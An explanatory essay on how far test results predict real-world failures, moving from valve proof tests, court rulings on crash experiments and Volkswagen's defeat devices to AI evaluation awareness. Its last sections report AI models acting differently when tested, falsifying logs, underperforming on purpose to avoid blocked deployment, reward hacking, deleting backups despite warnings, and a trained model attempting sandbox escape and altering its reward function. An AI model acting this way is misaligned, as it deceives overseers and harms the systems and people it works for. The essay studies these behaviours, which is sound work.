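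Inferring from a failed test that equipment will fail in use assumes that use is never easier than the test. This is usually true of a valve in an empty pipe, but a "no-flow" test can include a load that nobody intended. In October 1977, an auxiliary feedwater valve at Davis-Besse would not open at first during a monthly test. According to Toledo Edison's *Supplemental Information for LER NP-33-77-83*, gauges showed a pressure of about 800 pounds per square inch between the valve and the steam generator, caused by leaks in two other valves. In an emergency, the auxiliary pump would start and raise the pressure on the other side, reducing the difference that the motor had to overcome. The test therefore uncovered a real fault, the leaks, but did not prove that the valve would fail in an emergency.

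A valve's parts can also be under more strain when the pipe is empty. Generic Letter 89-10 warned that raising the torque switch setting, so that the motor can push harder against pressure, may expose the parts to larger forces when there is little or no load. A part that breaks in a no-load test might have survived under the pressure engineers chose the setting for.

The valve must also be in the same condition during the test as in use. The 1977 valve worked normally after someone moved it by hand, and the two valves in 1985 also worked after workers turned their handwheels. The first attempt after a long period at rest is therefore the most informative. Operators who loosen a valve before its official test may record a pass for a valve that would have failed in an emergency.

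Unlike some AI models, a valve doesn't respond differently because someone is testing it. Engineers can also rank valve tests by pressure, from easy to hard. There is no comparable scale for judging whether the coding agent's sandbox is easier or harder than a customer's server, so the agent's 12 deletions don't support the same inference.

### Hidden faults and proof tests

People usually notice when a pump that runs all day breaks down, but a standby pump can fail without anyone knowing until it is tested or needed in an emergency. A weakness can also go unnoticed in regular use. NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-37* describes a valve whose actuator had sheared keys, the small pieces of metal that lock a gear to its shaft. The valve seemed to work adequately in normal flow, so the operator did not at first realise how serious the problem was.

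Engineers run proof tests at fixed intervals to find hidden faults. They call a fault "dangerous undetected" if it would stop a safety device from doing its job and the device's own monitoring does not detect it. For a single device, or channel, a simple formula gives the average probability that such a fault will stop it from working when needed.

Suppose these faults arise at a constant rate λ per hour, and a perfect proof test every T hours finds them all, followed by a quick repair. Immediately after a test, the probability that the device has a fault is zero. It rises almost in a straight line to about λT just before the next test, as long as λT is small. The average is half of that:

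average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

If a device has a failure rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested yearly (T = 8,760 hours), its probability of failing on demand is 0.0088, or about one in 114.

Few proof tests find every fault. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90% of the faults, and the rest remain until engineers replace the device after ten years, or 87,600 hours. The faults that the test can find contribute 0.9 × 0.0088, or 0.0079. The others contribute 0.1 × 2×10⁻⁶ × 87,600 / 2, or 0.0088. The total is about 0.017, nearly double the figure for a perfect test, and more than half of it comes from the 10% of faults that the test misses.

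IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four bands called safety integrity levels. For functions that have to act no more than once a year, the bands are:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

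The same device falls in the band for level 2 with a perfect yearly test, but in the band for level 1 with the imperfect test.

Testing more often helps only with the faults that the test can find. If engineers ran the imperfect test every month, those faults would contribute only about 0.0007, but the faults it misses would still contribute 0.0088. Likewise, a stroke test in an empty pipe will find a dead motor or a jammed stem, but it will miss excessive friction under pressure however often operators repeat it.

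Repeated tests can also miss intermittent faults. In April 1985, one of the instruments that count neutrons in the Davis-Besse reactor failed. A technician tapped the front of a module and the reading came back. The NRC team reported that the instrument then passed its required test and that the plant declared it fit for service without looking for the cause.

The formula covers faults that arise at random over time, but not a wrong switch setting, which is present from the day someone makes it and causes the valve to fail whenever the load exceeds the setting. A mistake like this can also make redundant valves fail together. If two valves fail independently at the rate in the example, and a perfect test checks both once a year, both will have failed on only about one demand in 10,000. But at Davis-Besse, both auxiliary valves failed on the same night. The NRC's *Issue 122* identified this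 kind of shared failure, called common-mode failure, as a possible cause of losing all auxiliary feedwater.

A fault found by a proof test has usually existed for some time. If it arose at random, it has been present for half the interval between tests on average, and the device would have failed if needed during that time. The finding is strong evidence about performance in use, provided the test was no harder than a real demand. The danger also depends on how often the device is needed. If the device in the example has to act once every 20 years, it will fail when needed about once in 2,300 years with the perfect yearly test, and about once in 1,200 years with the imperfect one.

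## Laboratory tests as proof of a defect in normal use

When a product injures someone and the case goes to court, the product is often wrecked or gone. Experts then test another item of the same model, and the trial judge decides whether the jury may see the results. The judge must consider whether the results apply to the accident, though the standard is lower than the one an engineer would set before relying on a valve. The test has to resemble the accident closely enough to help the jurors more than it misleads them.

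### When a jury may see an experiment

US federal courts treat evidence as relevant if it makes an important fact more or less probable, but a judge may exclude it if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Experiments that re-create an accident must meet a more specific requirement. In an early statement of it, *Ramseyer v. Gen. Motors Corp* (1969), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit said that whoever offers the test must first show "substantial similarity between the tests conducted and actual conditions".

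The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. In *Jodoin v. Toyota Motor Corporation*, Judge Torruella (2002) considered the case of Shelley Jodoin, who was paralysed when another vehicle hit her 1988 Toyota pick-up from behind and it rolled over. Her expert tested how readily another 1988 truck rolled over, but the trial judge refused to admit the tests unless she could show that the two trucks were "virtually identical". He also wanted the second truck's history, which the expert didn't know. Jodoin had no other proof of a defect, so she lost.

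Torruella reversed the ruling. The two trucks had similar identification numbers, and the expert had crawled under the second one, examined its steering, suspension, tyres and springs, and found original parts and no sign of damage. Torruella held that this showed enough similarity, and that a fuller history was necessary only if something suggested that the second truck had changed. Toyota alleged that a dealership had made extensive repairs to that truck before the tests, and Torruella left the trial court to investigate the allegation. Toyota could point out any lesser differences to the jury.

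The appeal concerned only whether the tested truck was a fair stand-in for Jodoin's. The test results had never entered the record, so the appeals court ruled without knowing how the truck had performed.

A test on the right model can still fail because the conditions were wrong. In January 1982, Charles and Betty Jo Chase were driving home around midnight in a 1980 Chevrolet Citation when an oncoming car slid into their path. He braked, the cars collided, and she suffered brain damage. The jury awarded her $2.2 million after seeing films of brake tests on other Citations with the same brakes, one by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and one by the couple's expert. Widener (1988), in *Chase v. General Motors Corporation*, threw out the verdict, partly because of those films. He compared the conditions:

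| | The accident | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Downhill, curving left | Flat and straight |
| Surface | Snow and ice | Dry or wet |
| Temperature | Below freezing | Above freezing |
| Braking | Instinctive, as fast as possible | Measured force |

The same court had already applied the rule against the manufacturer. In *Gladhill v. General Motors* (1984), another Citation had left the road at night on a downhill curve. GM showed the jury a film of a Citation braking in a straight line on flat test ground, in daylight and dry weather, and won. On appeal, the court ordered a new trial, calling the results "largely irrelevant, if not misleading".

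Widener did not consider whether each difference made the test easier or harder than the accident. Ice has less grip than wet asphalt, so a car whose rear wheels lock on a wet runway will probably lock them on ice too. This resembles the reasoning about a valve that sticks in an empty pipe. But almost any car's wheels will lock on ice if the driver brakes hard enough, and GM argued that this collision was unavoidable. A runway test could show that the Citation's brakes locked early without showing that better brakes would have saved Mrs Chase.

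Which differences matter depends on what the test is meant to prove. Torruella contrasted two earlier cases. In one, the parties disputed how an ordinary driver would react to a broken axle, but the test driver was a professional who knew the axle was about to break. The court excluded the film of the test. In the other, the parties disputed the speed of a car that had left skid marks, and the only suggested difference between the test and the actual event was the drivers' skill. The appeals court held that the jury should have seen the test's stopping distances.

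### Experiments that leave out a safeguard

In *Barnes v. General Motors Corp* (1977), the Fifth Circuit considered a test that changed the product itself. Jerry Ray Barnes crashed his 1968 Camaro and said the accelerator had stuck. He argued that the left engine mount, which holds the engine to the frame, had separated, letting the engine lift under acceleration and jam the accelerator linkage.

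His expert demonstrated this on a Camaro that someone had converted into a race car. Its engine was bolted straight to the frame, without engine mounts. The expert undid the bolt on the left, loosened the one on the right and accelerated. The engine rose and the accelerator stuck, as the theory predicted.

But Barnes's own car had "roll-stop" mounts, designed to hold the engine down even if a mount separated. The experiment was done without that safeguard, so it did not test whether the safeguard would have worked, which was the question in the case. The appeals court held that the jury should not have heard about the experiment and ordered a new trial. There was other evidence against Barnes, since two witnesses said he had been drunk and he had twice said that he fell asleep.

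The court did not have to find that the roll-stops worked. An expert could have tested them by separating a mount on an unmodified Camaro. If the accelerator had still stuck, Barnes would have had much better evidence.

In a later unpublished decision, the Fifth Circuit rejected an expert's test of a Volkswagen Passat in a case about whether one particular BMW had a manufacturing defect. The two cars had different designs. Even a test on another car of the same design can't show that the factory made a mistake on one BMW, though it can reveal a fault in the design.

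### The looser rule for illustrating a principle

A party may also use an experiment to illustrate a general scientific principle. According to Torruella, the party then only has to show that the test was conducted properly. For example, an expert could use a model car to show why locked rear wheels make a car spin, without recreating the weather on the night of a crash.

The two uses are hard to tell apart because lawyers whose tests fail the similarity requirement have an obvious reason to call them illustrations. The *Gladhill* court remarked that almost any evidence of this kind could be called an illustration. Torruella asks whether the experiment looks enough like the accident for jurors to mistake it for a re-creation. Jodoin's experiment did, because the expert had used the same model of truck. Torruella cited a case about an exploding battery in which another court had reached the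 same conclusion about tests on batteries of the same type and make.

An illustration has to meet an easier rule, but it proves less. It can establish that a mechanism is physically possible, which is useful if the other side denies it. It gives no reason to believe that the mechanism operated in the accident or that customers often encounter it. Barnes's experiment might have illustrated how a lifting engine can jam a linkage, but his case depended on the engine lifting in a car with roll-stops.

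All these rulings concern what a jury may see in a dispute about one accident. A regulator that wants to ban or recall a product has to show what happens across thousands of homes or cars.

### Foam insulation: complaint homes, nine panels and 240 rats

In 1982 CPSC, the agency behind the mower standard, banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation in homes and schools. Installers made the foam on site and pumped it into the walls, where it gave off formaldehyde gas. When CPSC proposed the ban, its *Commission To Propose a Ban of Urea Formaldehyde Foam Insulation* put the number of insulated homes at more than 500,000 and reported about 1,600 complaints, which included breathing difficulties, nausea, and irritated skin and eyes. CPSC also believed that the gas could cause cancer.

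A year later a federal appeals court struck down the ban. The opinion by Clark (1983), in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, sets out how the agency had estimated the cancer risk:

1. It collected measurements from 1,164 insulated homes. Formaldehyde averaged 0.08 parts per million (ppm) over the nine years after installation, compared with 0.03 ppm in 103 homes without the foam.
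2. Laboratories filled simulated wall panels with foam and measured the gas they gave off. After 16 months the average was 0.13 ppm.
3. In an industry institute's study, 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 ppm for six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancer.
4. A computer model called Global 79 converted the rats' cancer rate at high doses into a human risk at household doses.

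For someone who spent 16 hours a day in an insulated home for nine years, the model gave an added cancer risk of 0 to 51 in a million using the home measurements and 0 to 37 in a million using the panels.

Clark found fault with each set of data. Of the 1,164 homes, 827 (71%) belonged to people who had complained and so had reason to suspect a problem. The industry attributed the high readings in many of these homes to faulty installation. CPSC had not measured a random sample and did not explain why.

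A Canadian study suggests how much this could matter. It found average formaldehyde levels of 0.054 ppm in foam-insulated homes that had been the subject of inquiries, 0.040 ppm in randomly chosen foam-insulated homes and 0.034 ppm in homes without the foam. The excess over homes without the foam was therefore about three times as large in the first group as in the second (0.020 against 0.006 ppm). CPSC objected, with some justification, that the study ignored the age of the foam. Formaldehyde levels are highest in the first months and then fall gradually over several years, so a sample of old foam would understate the levels when the foam was new.

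There were only nine panels, and seven of them averaged 0.07 ppm, so the other two must have averaged about 0.34 ppm to bring the overall figure to 0.13. The laboratories had also stored the panels for nine to twelve months under black plastic in an open carport. CPSC replied that conditions there were no worse than in a house without heating or air conditioning, but it was trying to estimate the risk in an average house.

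The agency argued that the results from the panels and the homes supported each other because they were similar. Clark disagreed, since a biased sample of homes and an unrepresentative set of panels can easily give similar results by chance.

Clark's reasoning about the rats is less convincing. He wrote that 20 more or fewer cancers would have altered the model's prediction drastically. Yet even with 20 fewer, more than a third of the animals would have had nasal cancer, leaving little doubt that the gas was dangerous to rats at that dose. The weak point was applying the result to houses. The rats breathed about 180 times the average level in the insulated homes, and at the study's two lower doses, 5.6 and 2.0 ppm, the number of cancers was not statistically significant. The model was based on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, with no safe level. Clark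 noted that this assumption was controversial but did not rule on it.

The industry cited eleven studies, covering about 10,000 workers exposed to formaldehyde, that found no significant increase in cancer. Clark rightly declined to treat this as proof of safety. Even the top of CPSC's estimate implied only about half an extra case among 10,000 people, and the studies did not account for how much gas the workers had breathed or for how long.

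As evidence of irritation, CPSC relied on investigations of 350 homes. Several members of a family often had the same symptoms, which often began just after installation and eased when people went out. Clark accepted that the complaints showed "a real problem", but not how likely it was in a typical household. To estimate that likelihood, CPSC used an expert committee's finding that somewhat less than 20% of healthy adults might react at 0.25 ppm. Clark called this "worth exactly nothing", because the committee had not said how severe the reactions would be, and 0.25 ppm was much higher than the level the foam normally produced after the first few months.

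The court accepted that a hazard existed but rejected the finding of unreasonable risk. It applied the balancing test from *Southland Mower*, which requires an estimate of how likely an injury is. Measurements in randomly chosen homes would have fixed the most basic fault in CPSC's case, but they would not have shown what 0.08 ppm does to a person.

CPSC asked for a rehearing, claiming that the court had made significant factual and legal errors. The Solicitor General then decided not to appeal, and the ban lapsed. According to CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, he assured the agency that his decision did not reflect disagreement with the merit of the ban.

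### The X-cars: brake tests and complaints from the road

The Chases' Citation was one of GM's 1980 "X-cars". The government had sued over the brakes of the whole line, seeking a complete recall and a $4 million fine. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the case covered 1.1 million cars.

NHTSA claimed that the rear wheels locked prematurely. A wheel locks and skids when the braking force exceeds the grip of its tyre:

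maximum braking force at a wheel = friction coefficient of tyre and road × vertical load on the wheel

Braking shifts a car's weight forward, so the rear tyres lose grip. If the front wheels lock first, the driver can't steer but the car tends to keep going straight, whereas a sideways push can make it spin if both rear wheels lock first.

To prevent this, the X-car had valves that limited the pressure to its rear brakes. Once the front pressure passed 350 pounds per square inch, one version of the valve let through 41% of any further increase and another let through 27%. At a front pressure of 850 pounds, the rear brakes would receive 555 pounds with the first valve (350 + 0.41 × 500) and 485 with the second.

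GM had an early warning from its own tests. The trial decision in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (Jackson, 1987) describes a durability test that GM ran in 1978, over 65,000 or 100,000 miles, and intended to be more abusive than anything a single car would suffer in its lifetime. Drivers hired from the general population reported premature rear lock-ups. Brake engineers rode in the cars and concluded that only one rear wheel was locking at a time, because its linings had overheated. They found glazed or cracked linings only on the wheels that had locked.

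GM set up a task force of about 20 engineers and supporting staff. In January 1979, it advised the company to start production on schedule because it believed these lock-ups would not happen to customers. That argument was reasonable in principle, because failure in a test harsher than normal use doesn't imply failure in normal use. But the task force also recommended changes to the rear brakes, and Starr notes in the appeal decision, *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), that testing was still incomplete.

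Drivers then complained. GM recalled 47,371 cars in 1981 and fitted them with the 27% valve. *General Motors X-Car Brake Lock-up*, by the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, says that NHTSA had tested this remedy in July and found that cars with the more "aggressive" linings, which grip harder, still locked up nearly every time on wet roads. *Department Of Transportation's Investigation Of Rear Brake Lockup Problems*, by the government's auditors at GAO, confirms that NHTSA had information at the time that cast doubt on the remedy.

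By February 1985 NHTSA had received more than 4,000 complaints that it considered probable premature lock-ups. At the trial, 12 drivers described cars that had spun 80 to 180 degrees under moderate or moderately hard braking. Each had experienced this more than once in an X-car and never in any other car. Another 41 gave similar evidence in depositions.

The law seemed to favour the government. In an earlier case about truck wheels that broke, the same appeals court had held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". The government did not have to identify an engineering cause, and the number of failures needed only to be more than trivial.

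Both courts nevertheless ruled for GM. A broken wheel is plainly a failure, but a car whose brakes work as designed can still skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road conditions. NHTSA therefore had to prove that the X-car's wheels locked earlier than a driver would reasonably expect, and Jackson regarded that expectation as partly subjective.

The brake tests did not provide a clear standard either. Jackson found that in tests by both GM and NHTSA, a substantial percentage of American cars from 1977 to 1984 showed some tendency to lock their rear wheels first. Manufacturers had designed the cars this way, accepting some instability in exchange for shorter stops. Federal rules set a maximum stopping distance but did not specify which wheels should lock first. A test showing that an X-car locked its rear wheels first could not, by itself, distinguish it from these other cars.

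The complaints had a similar weakness. About 4,000 complaints from 1.1 million cars is one for every 275 cars, but we can learn little from that rate without a comparable figure for other models. Publicity makes the comparison harder. In January 1983 NHTSA gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw it. Some owners may have complained only because of the film, though NHTSA had opened its formal investigation in 1981 because of an unusually high number of complaints. Starr upheld the judgment because the government had not met its burden of showing a defect across the whole class, which leaves open whether some versions of the car had bad brakes.

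### Toyota: induced faults and faults that leave no trace

Investigators sometimes receive complaints about a failure they cannot reproduce. An earlier NHTSA study of cars that suddenly accelerated found no malfunction that could produce high engine power without opening the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Some faults could open the throttle or make it stick, but the investigators expected to find traces of them afterwards. Subtler faults could raise engine power slightly and perhaps startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal.

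That reasoning is weaker for software, because a computer can fail and then work normally after a restart. When Toyota drivers reported unintended acceleration, NHTSA asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle control. NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and deliberately introduced faults.

Their 2011 report described how two simultaneous faults in the pedal sensor circuits, each within a narrow range of electrical resistance, could produce a large throttle opening. They found no evidence that this combination had occurred in customers' cars. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported, but added that the lack of proof did not mean the electronics could not cause them. NHTSA continued to blame sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped pedals.

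Two years later a jury in Oklahoma reached a different conclusion about one crash. In 2007 Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry when it sped out of control, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert, testified that corrupted memory could stop a task on the throttle computer and leave the throttle open. He also said this model's main memory lacked a form of error protection that NASA had believed was there.

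The plaintiffs' experts tested this by stopping the task in a Camry on rollers. The throttle stayed open, and the backup systems did not always close it promptly. Barr testified that if the driver was already braking, a backup system might not act until the driver released the brake, which few people would think of doing in a runaway car.

The experiment was good evidence of what would happen after the task stopped. It could not show how often memory corruption stops the task on the road, because the experts had stopped it themselves. No one could recover the fault from Bookout's car either. The jury had to weigh the test together with the code analysis and the evidence from the crash, and decide whether a software fault was more likely than not. It awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

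The verdict contradicts NASA's report less directly than it might seem to. NASA was looking for a likely cause of many reported incidents, while the jury was choosing between explanations of one and heard evidence that NASA did not have. A jury gives no detailed reasons, so the verdict does not show whether Barr was right about the software.

### Cars that recognised the test

Unlike the products in these disputes, Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when they were being tested. Regulators approve a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove the cars on ordinary roads.

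On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars met the limit when tested on rollers in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road too, except on hilly rural routes. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the Volkswagens' excess emissions on the instruments or on road driving in general.

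In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in nearly half a million Volkswagen cars had used signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure to recognise a test. The emission controls worked fully during the test and less effectively on the road. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, raises a similar difficulty, though it can arise without anyone programming it in.

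US rules already covered this kind of deception. They define a "defeat device" as a control that makes the emission system less effective in conditions reasonably expected "in normal vehicle operation and use". Exceptions include cases where the official test substantially includes those conditions or where the control protects the vehicle against damage or accident. EU law has a very similar definition.

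Lawyers then disagreed about what counted as normal use. In case C-693/18 (2020), the EU Court of Justice considered software that recognised the approval test and, during the test, recirculated more exhaust gas through the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides. The court held that this software was a defeat device, even though ordinary driving might occasionally resemble the test closely enough to switch on the cleaner mode.

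Case C-128/20 (2022) was harder because the control responded to the weather. The system cleaned the exhaust fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C and the car was below 1,000 metres. The court held that normal use means real driving conditions as they usually are in the EU, which include colder weather, rather than the conditions in a warm test laboratory.

The court also read the engine-protection exception narrowly. A control qualified only if it was strictly necessary to avoid an immediate risk of damage or accident, serious enough to endanger people while the car was moving. Preventing wear or dirt was not enough. Even a control that met this test fell outside the exception if it reduced exhaust cleaning for most of the year in normal driving.

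## AI models in constructed test scenarios

Like Volkswagen's cars, AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Constructed scenarios, which evaluators write to bring out a particular behaviour, contain many clues that they are tests. In November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI reported how much behaviour in one such test differed from behaviour in live operation, and what might explain the difference.

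### How evaluators build and score a scenario

Evaluators often start from a known failure. OpenAI finds some failures with auditor agents, AI models that alter a task, observe the tested model's response and adjust their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an audit finds a failure that existing tests miss, OpenAI builds a fixed test for it and uses that test to compare models.

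To build a test, evaluators write instructions that give the model a role and a task, supply the tools it needs (often simulated), and put the trigger situation where the model will come across it. They decide in advance what counts as a failure. Then they run the model many times, because its behaviour varies from run to run, and report the share of runs in which it failed. A short script can detect some failures, such as a missing folder, but a person or a second AI model has to read the transcript to detect others, such as a misleading status report.

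*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) describes several scenarios from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In one, an agent receives an impossible programming task, and the evaluators check whether it submits work that it falsely claims is complete. In another, the agent has recorded values above a required threshold and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. This scenario's instructions also push the agent strongly towards a goal. That makes failures easier to find and study, but ordinary users may never push so hard.

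A control version of a scenario can help evaluators identify what triggers a behaviour. A third scenario tests whether a model will underperform on purpose. The model learns that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment. In the control version, it learns that scoring below the threshold will block deployment. At different points in the model's training, Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often it reasoned about being evaluated. The rate rose significantly only in the version that gave the model a reason to underperform, although the model was told in both versions that it was being evaluated.

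The resulting percentages depend on the scenario as much as on the model, and developers have been fairly open about this. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic wrote in its account that people need to understand how often, and in what circumstances, AI systems might attempt harmful actions, but it called the science of such tests "new and far from mature".

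OpenAI later discounted particular scores more directly. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, it published results from conversational tests of forbidden content but wrote that it did not believe they reflected real-world risk for this model, which it did not plan to release in a general chat application. The situations that trigger the behavior would seldom arise in the model's use. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on 14 models from six developers and presented the results as what its researchers find when they "actively look for substantial agentic misalignment", meaning agents that act against their developers' or users' intentions.

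### Warnings in a test and in real coding work

Hsu and Arnesen could check one scenario-based test against live operation. The test, which the Argentine news site Infobae calls "Respecting warnings", measures whether an agent heeds warnings during a task. For comparison, they took situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where agents had faced a similar choice while working for real users.

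The six models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real work. An estimate of how often these agents ignore warnings would have been too high for every model if it were based on the test alone.

The test exaggerated the hazard, but the agents were still far from reliable in use. Infobae reports an overall success rate of 46.1% in the test. If that is a simple average over the six models, their average success rate in the real situations must have been between about 56% and 84%, so they ignored at least one warning in six.

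Evaluators can't correct the scores from other tests by adding the gap back. The coding agent that deleted the backups heeded 28 of its 40 warnings, or 70%. Adding 10.2 points would put its success rate in use at about 80%, but adding 37.4 points would put it at 107%, which is impossible.

The scores were more useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models with better scores tended to do better in production too, so a developer choosing between two models would have some reason to prefer the one that scored better. Six models are too few to establish this firmly, a limitation Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge.

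They also acknowledge that the match between test cases and real cases is only approximate. If the warnings in the Codex logs were clearer than those in the test, or if the agent had to give up less to obey them, some of the gap would come from the test's difficulty rather than from the models recognising the test.

### What the models took the test to be about

These models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search it for remarks about being tested. Depending on the model, such remarks appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Noticing the test may have made the models careless, but these rates alone don't establish that.

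Hsu and Arnesen told the agents that they were in an evaluation, and this produced no significant change. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents had already worked this out in most runs.

What the model thought the test was for made much more difference. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The two aims call for opposite behaviour, because an agent guarding against prompt injection should disregard orders it finds in files, such as a note that reads "backups, do not delete".

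These percentages don't prove that a wrong guess caused the failures. Odd wording might make a model suspect an attack and also make the warning easier to ignore. To separate these effects, Hsu and Arnesen told the models the aim of the test, correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Success rose substantially when they named the correct aim and fell substantially when they named an incorrect one, which is good evidence that what a model takes the aim to be affects its behaviour. The models that most often stated a wrong aim also had the largest gaps between test and use. But nearly four in ten runs with the correct aim still failed, so confusion about the aim can't explain all the failures.

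Evaluators could apply the same method to the backups scenario by running it again with an extra line explaining that the test measures whether the agent respects warnings. Few customers would give an agent such a strong hint, so this version should be easier than live operation. An agent that still deleted the folder would have failed under easy conditions, like the valve that sticks in an empty pipe, and the evaluators would have good reason to expect deletions in use. If the deletions stopped, the evaluators would learn only that the agent can heed the note when someone tells it what they want.

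### Which way a test errs

Concern about models that behave well only under test predates this comparison. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

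Models' ability to recognise tests has kept growing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, the earlier flagship model. Models may also hide this awareness or not mention it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The report considers a model that deliberately underperforms to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring.

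Some experiments find that models behave better when they believe they are in a test. *WARP* studied agents that use a web browser and may encounter prompt injections on the pages they visit. On one benchmark, adding a statement that this was an evaluation cut the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated statement of the same length did not. If agents also treat ordinary runs of this benchmark as tests, its results probably understate how often attacks would succeed in deployment.

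The same words can change two models' behavior in opposite directions. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an independent researcher's analysis of 32,170 runs, includes prompts stating that safety researchers are about to review the model's response. With these prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them, though neither mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning.

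How much a bad result proves depends on how the test setting affects the model's behavior. If the setting makes the model more careful, a failure is stronger evidence that the model is unsafe when deployed, because it happened under conditions that favored good behavior. If the setting makes the model less careful, the test will overstate the failure rate in deployment. For most scenarios, nobody has measured which effect the setting has, and Hsu and Arnesen's result shows that evaluators can't assume it makes the model more careful.

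GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading over time, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. That would follow if greater awareness of being tested raised the newer model's scores. But greater awareness could have lowered its scores on a test like the one about warnings, where some models misjudge the test's aim.

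### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI's researchers use the word *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that goes beyond the scenario's story. They borrowed it from tabletop games, where players metagame when they use outside knowledge to choose a move. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, it may follow an instruction only because a monitor might catch it if it didn't. Its reasoning can also be wrong. It may recognise a safety test containing dangerous instructions but conclude that the grader will reward it for obeying them.

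Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked metagaming during the training of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The share of alignment-test runs in which o3 remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. This stage did not include alignment tests. More metagaming did not consistently lead to better or worse behaviour, and in several scenarios the model misbehaved at a high rate throughout this stage.

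The authors also compared a version from late in that stage with the o3 that OpenAI released:

| Scenario | Metagaming, late in the stage | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late in the stage | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid an unwanted consequence | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

An evaluator who had tested only the unfinished model would have greatly overestimated one behaviour and greatly underestimated the other. Even the improvement in the log scenario is hard to interpret, because the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to keep honest logs for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its metagaming.

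In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams show that a model can stop mentioning a test and still respond to it. They trained coding models to use type hints, labels for the kind of data a program expects, more often in contexts that looked like evaluations. They then suppressed every remark about evaluation that they could detect in the models' reasoning. The gap in type-hint use between the two contexts was still 7% in one model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment can't show how common such behaviour is. It does mean that the rates of stated awareness in Hsu and Arnesen's study may understate actual awareness in both settings.

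### A model that misbehaved when it saw a grader

Developers train agents partly by setting them tasks and rewarding success, often using a program to check whether they succeeded. If a task is broken or impossible, an agent may be able to earn the reward only by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The Japanese technology site ITmedia reports that Anthropic noticed signs of it while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and undid three days of training. Two months later the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to review them, and found reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the tasks in use.

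Qi and colleagues at Anthropic then deliberately trained a version of Claude on 80 tasks where cheating had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model tried to escape from its sandbox, attacked internal and outside systems, and altered its own reward function, the program that scored it. Anthropic did not find comparably dangerous behaviour in the same model before this training or in its released models. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that training on these tasks caused the change. Anthropic published the findings in August 2026 alongside *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its response to incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems.

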